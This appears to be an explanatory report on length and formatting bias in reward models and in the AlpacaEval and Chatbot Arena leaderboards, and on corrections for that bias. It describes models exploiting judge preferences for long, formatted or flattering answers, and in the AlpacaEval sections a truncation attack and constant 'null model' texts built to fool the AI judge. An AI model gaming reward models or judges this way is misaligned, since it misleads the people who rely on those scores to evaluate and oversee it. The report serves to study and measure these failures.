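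Methods that keep scoring a model's newest answers during training increased formatting further. A single round on 20,000 prompts added about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. PPO also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO. Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-n sampling exploits these preferences too. They suggest this happens because a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

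Whether the added formatting is a fault depends on what readers want. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three AI judges. Across all features, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time.

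Both the reward models and people usually favoured the version with a list, and they disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A chat model that uses more lists after preference training may therefore be accurately reflecting its readers' tastes, though these judgments didn't test whether lists improve understanding or decisions. The evidence of a mismatch is stronger for jargon and for vagueness, meaning text that covers many points without being specific. Disagreement exceeded 50% for each, and counts of words or bullets don't measure either.

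### From small open models to commercial releases

These experiments show that preference training can make answers longer and more formatted, even when the data is only slightly imbalanced. They can't show that this happened in any particular commercial release. Most of the trained models had between 2.8 and 8 billion parameters, and each experiment used one reward and a narrow set of prompts. Commercial developers mix many rewards and may already penalize length.

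Nobody outside OpenAI can attribute the jump in length from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo to reward overoptimization, because doing so would require the company's reward models and versions of the chat model from before and after each training stage. Ideally, OpenAI would also repeat the training with the preference for length removed.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters and recorded the average length of its answers on AlpacaEval at each stage. Training it to imitate example answers, before any preference training, raised the average from 1,385 to 2,061, so answers can get longer without a faulty reward. PPO with a reward model that strongly favoured long answers then left the average almost unchanged, at 2,048, which shows that a faulty reward doesn't always increase length.

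Answers could also grow longer between releases because the example answers used in training got longer. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions of every intermediate version of an open model, where developers publish those versions.

### Removing length from the reward

If answers grow longer because of an unwanted preference for length, removing that preference should shorten them without making them worse. The simplest approach is to change the training run but not the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length, rescaled rewards and a rule that ignored very long answers. Compared with ordinary PPO, these changes usually shortened answers and always lowered reward scores, but the answers were still longer than the starting model's. In two of the three settings, the length penalty stopped the reward from rising at all.

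Park and colleagues had more success with DPO. They subtracted α × length from the reward, which adds a term to the gap that DPO tries to widen:

gap = β log ratio of chosen answer − β log ratio of rejected answer + α(length of chosen − length of rejected)

The log ratios are the same as in ordinary DPO. When the chosen answer is longer, the last term accounts for part of the preference, so the pair changes the model less, while a pair with a shorter chosen answer changes it more. At the same average length, the corrected models' win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Even where the corrected answers were shorter than ordinary DPO's, the win rates didn't differ significantly. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, the correction may have reduced quality even less than that comparison suggests.

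A follow-up, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), changes how DPO counts the probability of the extra text in longer answers. It reports answers 10–40% shorter with better performance.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the reward model instead. Their model produces two scores that are trained so that their sum predicts people's choices. Training also pushes one score to follow length closely and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length score and trains the chat model on the other. In their test, this second score had almost no correlation with length across the whole set of answers, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from models trained this way.

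The corrected reward model still chose the longer answer more often than people did. People chose it in 66% of the test pairs. The accuracies reported for pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and for pairs where they preferred the shorter one, imply that the corrected model chose the longer answer about 73% of the time and the ordinary model about 78%. A score can be unrelated to length across answers to many different prompts and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Chat models train on differences between answers to the same prompt, so this remaining preference can still affect them.

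Zhang and colleagues applied the two-score idea to formatting, which cut the reward model's preference for bold text from 89% to 54.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 54%. Accuracy changed little on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Deleting every pair that contained formatting also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy. When the researchers ranked eight chat systems with a corrected reward model, all four Llama-based systems fell in the ranking and all four based on GPT-4 or Claude rose.

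Huang and colleagues' post-hoc reward calibration, which needs no retraining, estimates the average score of answers at each length and subtracts it, so each answer is scored relative to others of similar length. Processing 300,000 scored answers took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the method raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for a fixed length penalty. The largest gain was 9.2 points, and the worst result was a loss of about one point. When they used the adjusted scores to choose pairs for DPO, length-controlled win rates improved in all four combinations of chat model and reward model that they tried.

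A third approach adds training pairs that break the link between length and quality. Kim and colleagues took 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer had won and asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers, changing either the length or the content and keeping the other the same. In 47.4% of the comparisons they checked, the reward model reversed its choice for most of the rewrites that changed only length. The figure would probably be lower for preference data as a whole, since these were all pairs that the longer answer had won.

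Training on the rewritten pairs produced a chat model whose answers were 45% shorter than those from ordinary PPO, yet its win rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. But the corrected reward model scored between 49% and 53% in every category of RewardBench, which is about chance. On comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. Random scores would do equally well on that test of length bias, so the chat model's improvement is hard to explain and needs repeating with a stronger reward model. In the same experiment, the two-score method produced short answers that won only 11.3% of the time.

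Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on rewritten pairs to correct for all five of their features. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, mostly because they handled vagueness and jargon better. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the new pairs taught the models to give lists lower scores even though people liked them. RewardBench scores barely changed, so that benchmark would not have revealed the difference. The team didn't train a chat model on the corrected scores.

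Much of the later work addresses this risk of overcorrection. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues argue that earlier corrections lowered accuracy by ignoring cases where people have good reason to want a longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) drops the assumption that every extra word adds the same amount to the reward and fits a curve instead. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* trains a reward model to separate a preference for content from a request for a particular length.

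### Side effects of the corrections

Newer reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* reports four tests of reward models trained to avoid length bias, in which the rank correlation between length and score ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Some of that correlation may reflect better content in longer answers. A correction tested in the paper left the correlation about the same in three cases and raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 in the fourth.

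Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the calibration method on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most recent models tended to score shorter ones higher after calibration, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher after calibration. Selecting answers by calibrated score lowered mathematics accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model. On AlpacaEval, it lowered length-controlled win rates in two cases and raised them in two others.

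Their own length-penalty experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to each prompt against their group's average. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a recent reward model, with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and ran each version four times. Answers averaged 204 tokens with no penalty and 170 with the strong one. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty shortened answers without reducing accuracy.

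The runs without a penalty kept the starting model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt add words, so a model penalized for length can drop them first. Reward models also tend to reward a confident tone.

Optimising for reward may also make models agree with users more. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattery, although flattery did not increase significantly in their training runs.

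They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can help one starting chat model and harm another, because each writes different answers during training. Developers therefore have to train or select with the corrected reward, then measure the quality and side effects of the new answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of corrections. Twelve reported better answers without adequately checking for side effects, and none measured whether the trained model had become overconfident.

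## How length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts an AI judge's verdicts

Researchers can also correct for length when they compare finished models. Stanford University's AlpacaEval has done this by default since March 2024. It uses regression to derive a length-controlled win rate from the AI judge's unchanged verdicts.

### How AlpacaEval scores a model

For each of the 805 instructions, the judge compares the model's answer with the baseline's. Since January 2024, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo has been both baseline and judge. The software shuffles the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour the first one. The judge gives a probability, so a 70% preference for the model's answer counts as 0.7 of a win. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the instructions. According to the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, a run costs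 less than $10 and takes under three minutes.

AlpacaEval's designers knew from the start that their judge favored long answers, but they left this uncorrected because people had a similar preference. PyPI's *alpaca eval* page reports that the original GPT-4 judge chose the longer answer 68% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time, compared with 64% and 61% for human annotators. A rule that always picks the longer answer matches the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, while a single annotator matches the others only 65.7%. The maintainers suspect that the annotators' preference for longer answers reflects how the 16 crowd workers did the task more than what people want.

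After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues added the length correction because, they write, developers could now exploit the AI judge's biases far more than human biases.

### The regression

For each model, the researchers fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction:

log odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

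The first term is the difference in general strength between the model m and the baseline b. With only this term, this would be a Bradley–Terry model. In the second term, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The third term accounts for instructions that suit one of the two models better, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x.

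The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero, then flattens towards 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, and one three standard deviations longer gets 0.995. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because they expected each extra stretch of text to sway the judge less than the one before. It also treats longer and shorter answers symmetrically, so the two win rates still add up to 100% if the model and baseline swap places, and a model compared with itself still scores 50%. Dividing the win rate by answer length would lose both properties.

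To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set ΔL to zero, which removes the second term, and average the predicted probabilities:

controlled rate = 100 × average of 1 / (1 + e^(−[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]))

Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with θ_m − θ_b = −0.4, and φ is 0.8. Without the instruction term, the model wins 40% of the time when the two answers are equally long, 55% when its answer is one standard deviation longer, 59% at two and 60% at three. Its length-controlled win rate is 40% in all four cases.

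Statisticians call this quantity a controlled direct effect. Length is a mediator because the choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict. The regression removes any effect the model has on the verdict through length, including the effect of useful content that made the answer longer.

The researchers first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together and then fit the other terms one model at a time, so adding a new model never changes the scores of the old ones. Because each model is fitted separately, its φ comes from comparing the instructions on which it wrote relatively long answers with those on which it wrote relatively short ones. If a model wrote much longer answers than the baseline on every instruction, the length term would hardly vary, and the regression could not easily separate the effect of length from the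 model's quality. The correction may therefore work worst on the most uniformly wordy models.

### Asking models to be brief or thorough

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran each of six models three times, once with no extra instruction, once with a request for as much detail as possible, and once with a request to be as concise as possible without omitting anything necessary.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
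|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (gpt4_1106_preview) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate across a range of 41 points. Its length-controlled rate moved by less than 10 points, and Mixtral's by less than one. Length control had a weaker effect on the other models. It narrowed GPT-4's range only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and Claude 2.1's from 15.2 to 12.1. These ranges are smaller in relative terms because the two models' controlled rates are higher overall, but Claude 2.1 could still gain five points when asked for more detail.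 Mixtral ranks second among the six models when all are asked to be concise and fourth when none has an extra instruction.

Some of this remaining movement may be legitimate. A brief answer can leave out something the reader needed, and a good measure should then give it a lower score.

The researchers also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for the 38 models on both lists. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase is suggestive, but its bootstrap p-value of 0.07 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Arena voters may themselves favour long answers.

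Two simpler corrections performed worse. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. A length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer was longer than the baseline's with its win rate on instructions where its answer was shorter.

| Measure | Relative variation across the three prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by cutting answers short |
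|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

### The truncation attack

The last column comes from an attack that Dubois and colleagues tried on their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for the few that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting "model" was useless, with a raw win rate of 3.7%. But nearly all its short answers lost and its full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well if it wrote more. Its length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

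To correct this, length-controlled AlpacaEval adds a mild penalty on large values of φ, a form of regularization. The regression now attributes poor results first to the model's weakness and uses length only to explain what is left over. The penalty cut the truncated answers' score to 12.2%, still more than three times their raw rate, and had almost no effect on ordinary models' scores.

A model could benefit in the same way without anyone trying to cheat. If it writes shorter answers on the subjects it knows least about, the regression may attribute some of the losses caused by its ignorance to the length of its answers.

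### Which models gained and lost

The correction reshuffled the leaderboard of March 2024.

| Model | Mean length in characters | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | +5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, PairRM and DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral, PairRM and KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
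| Yi 34B Chat with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

Claude 3 Opus gained 11.4 points, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were among the shortest near the top of the table, climbed 20 places. Three open models with answers longer than 2,000 characters each fell eight places. On raw win rates, the Snorkel and Contextual AI models had both ranked above Claude 3 Opus. Guanaco fell 12 places, but this means little because it lost only half a point in the lower part of the table, where scores are close together.

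Proprietary models mostly rose, and the biggest losses in rank were among open models trained on preferences. From these shifts, Dubois and colleagues suggested that open models had exploited the judge's length bias. However, the correction itself largely determines the direction of each shift, because it tends to raise models whose answers were shorter than the baseline's average of 2,049 characters and lower models whose answers were longer. Qwen1.5, an open model with fairly short answers, gained 10.1 points. The shifts show that the judge had rewarded length, but not how models came to write long answers.

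### Exploited bias or copied style

The developers of these open models may have trained them on long, structured text because people admired GPT-4 Turbo's answers in that style, not because a judge favored it. If so, the models' answers should have been long even before preference training. If the judges' bias was responsible, preference training should have raised the raw win rate more than the length-controlled one.

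All three open models that lost eight places have PairRM in their names. *S-SPPO* (2026) describes PairRM as a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, which developers can use to choose the winning and losing answers for training. A July 2024 leaderboard snapshot, preserved in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, allows a rough before-and-after comparison for two of the three models.

| Model | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
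|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral, PairRM and KTO | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| Yi 34B Chat | 29.7 | 27.2 |
| Yi 34B Chat with PairRM | 31.2 | 28.8 |

Assuming that Contextual AI started from this version of Mistral, its tuning added 18.5 points to the raw win rate and 12.6 to the length-controlled one. About a third of the apparent improvement therefore came through length, as the exploitation account predicts. Adding PairRM to Yi 34B Chat raised both rates by about 1.5 points. The correction already lowered Yi's win rate by 2.5 points without PairRM, so whatever made Yi wordy had happened earlier.

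Imitation alone can also produce the pattern. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), the model trained only to imitate example answers wrote the longest responses of any version tested, averaging 312 tokens, and lost the most points under length control (4.6). Kim and colleagues likewise found that imitation made answers much longer before preference training began.

The evidence therefore supports exploitation for Contextual AI's model but doesn't establish the cause for Yi. Exploitation can also be unintentional. A model trained on pairs selected with PairRM will learn PairRM's preferences, and its AlpacaEval score will rise if GPT-4 Turbo shares them. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) regard most such biases as unintended results of the training data.

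### Gains that length control leaves in place

Once the length-controlled win rate became the headline figure, developers had a new target. In July 2024, GPT-4o led Klu's table with 57.5%. By December, a tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with only 9 billion parameters had reached 76.7%. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point to a similar case, in which a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 44.7% while Meta's own 70-billion-parameter version scored 34.4%. They caution that such a result alone is not evidence of a better training method.

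Length can't account for the scores that *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) lists for ten preference-training methods applied to the same Llama model. Nine had higher length-controlled win rates than raw win rates. The exception, CPO, produced the longest answers. The best method reached 51.9%, more than double the 22.9% that Klu lists for the untuned model. Either these methods made the answers much better or they appealed to the judge in ways unrelated to length.

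*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that favours the second possibility. It lists a length-controlled win rate of 6.8% for a Llama model trained only on example answers and 19.2% for the same kind of model after DPO. But when publicly released models of this type were tested on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model trained only on example answers scored 26.4% and the DPO model 16.3%. All eight preference-training methods scored below the model trained only on example answers. Qu and colleagues warn that scores from the new judge may not be comparable with older results. Because the prompts and the judge both differ from AlpacaEval's, the experiment can't show which of them removed the gains.

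A judge's bias toward text that resembles its own is one likely way that length-controlled win rates can still be inflated. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o both to rate training answers and to judge the final models, and their Llama model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. When a larger Llama model rated the training answers instead, only 62% of that gain remained. The larger Llama may be a worse rater, but some of the difference could also come from training the model on ratings from the same judge that later scored it.

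The regression in length-controlled AlpacaEval has no term for lists, headings or bold text, although Dubois and colleagues say that it could include them. A model that adds headings without adding length therefore keeps any advantage they bring. In an example in AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI, the judge prefers GPT-4 Turbo's account of how US states got their names to GPT-4's, and its explanation mentions both bold headings and a wider range of examples.

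### High scores for constant answers

Zheng and colleagues showed that a model can get a high controlled win rate without responding to the instructions. They built "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction. Constant answers that praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. But a constant text designed to make the judge misread the comparison had a raw win rate of 59.5% and a controlled rate of 76.8%. An automated search for a more effective version raised these rates to 76.9% and 86.5%. At the time, the highest controlled rate that AlpacaEval's maintainers had verified for a real model was 57.5%. The attack didn't require access to the test instructions.

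Length control made the problem worse because the constant texts were short, and the regression predicted that they would have won even more often at the baseline's length. The regression can remove the influence of length from a verdict, but it cannot detect that the verdict was wrong for another reason.

Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce text this strange, so the attack isn't evidence that released chat models produce anything similar. But it shows that a high length-controlled win rate isn't enough to prove that a model's answers are good.

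### AlpacaEval in 2026

The public leaderboard has not been updated since 27 December 2024, according to Klu, and includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. The highest score in its data file belongs to a null model. OpenAI has shut down the standard judge, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, though its *Deprecations* page gives the date as 26 March 2026 in one list and 23 October 2026 in another.

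Researchers still use the benchmark to compare training methods on small open models. Qu and colleagues made the controlled rate their main AlpacaEval measure in October 2026, as did *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) in June. Others have changed parts of the test:

- *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) kept GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline but used GPT-4.1 as the judge.
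- *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used a smaller judge, told it not to prefer an answer merely for being longer, and reported only raw win rates.
- Tsai and colleagues published results in November 2026 from experiments they had run in 2024, with GPT-4o as the judge. They note that their figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

Changing the judge can change scores substantially. When Dubois and colleagues tried three different judges, five models stayed in the same order, but Mistral Large's controlled rate was 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself. The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena also applies only to the original judge and baseline. A controlled rate from 2026 can therefore be used to rank the models within one paper, but not to tell whether a new release has improved on the models of 2024. The replacement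 judges will also become unavailable, since OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027.

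## How Chatbot Arena's style control adjusts human votes

Human voters also favour longer answers, so a leaderboard built on their votes needs its own correction. Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, began as a project of LMSYS, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024 to estimate how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. Its post *Does style matter?* presented the method as a way to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested.

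### Adding style to the regression

Style control adds four terms to the ordinary leaderboard's Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' strengths. Each Z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens, markdown headers, bold text or lists. Each γ is the weight of that feature in voters' choices. A single regression estimates all the strengths and weights from the votes, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

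LMSYS measures each difference relative to the two answers' total:

Z = (A − B) / (A + B)

Style control divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so the same 20-token gap produces a larger value when the answers are short. The value is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. An answer twice as long as its opponent always gets 0.33, so 2,000 tokens against 1,000 gives the same value as 40 against 20.

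The ratio works less well for formatting. If B's answer has no lists, A's answer gets the maximum value of 1 whether it has one list or ten.

LMSYS further normalizes the four features to a common scale so that their weights are comparable. It doesn't specify the method, so the conversions below assume the usual one, which expresses each value in standard deviations.

Style control estimates one length effect from everyone's votes and applies it to all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model. With a shared effect, votes on other models help estimate how much length matters. The drawback is that style control assumes extra length sways voters equally, regardless of the model or the question.

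The regression gives every model its own strength term, so it estimates the weight of length mostly from variation within pairs of models. If model A beats model B more often on questions where A's answer is unusually long compared with B's, the regression attributes that difference in win rate to length. It then uses the same weight to adjust for consistent differences in length between models.

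### The weight of length and formatting in 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression three times: with all four features, with length alone, and with formatting alone. The middle columns of this table convert the weights from the four-feature regression into the advantage that a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature gives when two models are equally strong. The last column gives the weight of length from the length-only regression and the weight of each kind of formatting from the formatting-only regression.

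| Feature | Weight with all four features | Win probability | Rating points | Weight in the partial version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 | 0.056 |

The win probability for length is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or 56.2%. Converting it to rating points requires the leaderboard's scale. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces rating code from one of Arena's notebooks, which follows the convention in chess that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If the style-control code used the same scale, the length effect is

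400 × 0.249 / ln 10 ≈ 43 points

Arena has also described its scores as regression coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1,000. Taken literally, this formula would make the effect about 100 points, but the win probability would still be 56%.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a lead of about 70 points, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Removing the length effect reduces the lead to about 27 points, at which A would win 54% of votes. Length would then account for more than half of A's original lead.

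When the regression leaves out length, the weight of lists more than triples, from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be long, so the higher weight includes votes associated with length. LMSYS calls length the dominant factor and the markdown effects second-order.

These weights are averages, and the rank of a model with unusual formatting can still change a lot. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, to 8th when it controlled only for formatting, and to 10th when it controlled for both. A correction for length alone, like AlpacaEval's, would have missed most of the rise to 10th.

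### Newer releases against their predecessors

If a new release outranks the previous one only because its answers are longer and more formatted, it should lose that lead under style control. LMSYS's rankings from August 2024 allow a rough test of this and include a separate ranking for hard prompts.

| Release | Overall | Overall with style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts with style control |
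|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 16 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (gpt-4-0125-preview) | 17 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 (gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09) | 11 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (gpt-4o-2024-05-13) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (gpt-4o-2024-08-06) | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-4o (chatgpt-4o-latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
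| Gemini 1.5 Pro, April 2024 preview | 11 | 18 | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1 August 2024 experimental | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 27 August 2024 experimental | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Style control doesn't change the order of the six OpenAI models in the overall ranking. It shrinks the gap between the November 2023 and April 2024 versions of GPT-4 Turbo from five places to two, but widens GPT-4o's lead over the April version from six places to seven. With or without style control, January's GPT-4 Turbo ranks below November's and August's GPT-4o ranks below May's, so newer releases don't always rank higher.

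On hard prompts, the April version of GPT-4 Turbo loses its lead over the November version, and the two tie for seventh. GPT-4o remains ahead of both. Some of the April version's apparent improvement may therefore have come from style, but style can't easily explain GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo.

Style control makes the progress from the April preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro to the May release look larger, widening the gap between them from one place to eight. Controlling for formatting alone moved the April preview down to 21st. Google evidently improved something besides length and markdown between the two versions, or the May version benefited less from markdown and more from some feature the regression doesn't control for. The August versions kept their eight-place lead over the May release under style control.

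Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. It also stayed ahead of Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger model, which rose from 16th to 10th.

Ranks are a coarse measure, since models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a rank and a small change in score may move a model several places or none. ChatGPT-4o might have lost most of its lead and still come first. A model's rank also depends on how the scores of nearby models change. LMSYS describes Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, as rising substantially, but it ranked sixth overall both before and after the adjustment, and on hard prompts it rose only from fourth to third.

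The comparison also leaves out the sharp growth in answer length from GPT-4 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. LMSYS's published ranks include the November model but neither of the earlier GPT-4 snapshots, so they can't show how much of the November model's lead depended on its longer answers.

### Small models with large-model ranks

The most dramatic falls were among small models.

| Model | Overall | Length control only | Formatting control only | Both | Hard prompts | Hard prompts with both |
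|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, August 2024 experimental | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Before the adjustment, all three small models shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model. Afterwards, Claude rose to fourth and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell to 18th. Formatting accounted for more of GPT-4o mini's fall than length did, while controlling for either one alone lowered Grok-2 mini by nine places.

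GPT-4o mini is a clearer example of a style-dependent advance than any step between OpenAI's larger models. Released in July 2024, it ranked ten places above the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo without style control, but the two tied for 11th with it. On hard prompts, style control turned GPT-4o mini's seven-place lead into a four-place deficit.

A small model can learn to copy a large model's formatting more easily than it can learn to solve harder problems, which would produce this pattern. The style could have come from preference training or from imitating larger models' answers, and the ranks aren't enough to tell which. Imitation would not require any overoptimization of the small model itself.

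### Enthusiasm and emoji

The four features leave out tone. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. They added emoji count and the tone of the answers to the regression.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, labeled the chatbot's tone. It received the whole conversation, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, and chose one of five labels. For example, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful. The regression gave the following weights. The right-hand column comes from a version that left out length and markdown.

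| Feature | All features | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Positive answers did better than neutral ones, though length still had by far the largest weight. In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for a roast and voted for the models that gave them one.

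The 64% figure overstates the effect of enthusiasm because it comes from raw votes, and very positive answers may have been longer or come from stronger models. In the full regression, the weights for very positive and neutral answers differ by only 0.054. The researchers don't give the scale of the tone variables, but if it resembles the scale for length, enthusiasm alone accounts for only a small part of very positive answers' lead in raw votes.

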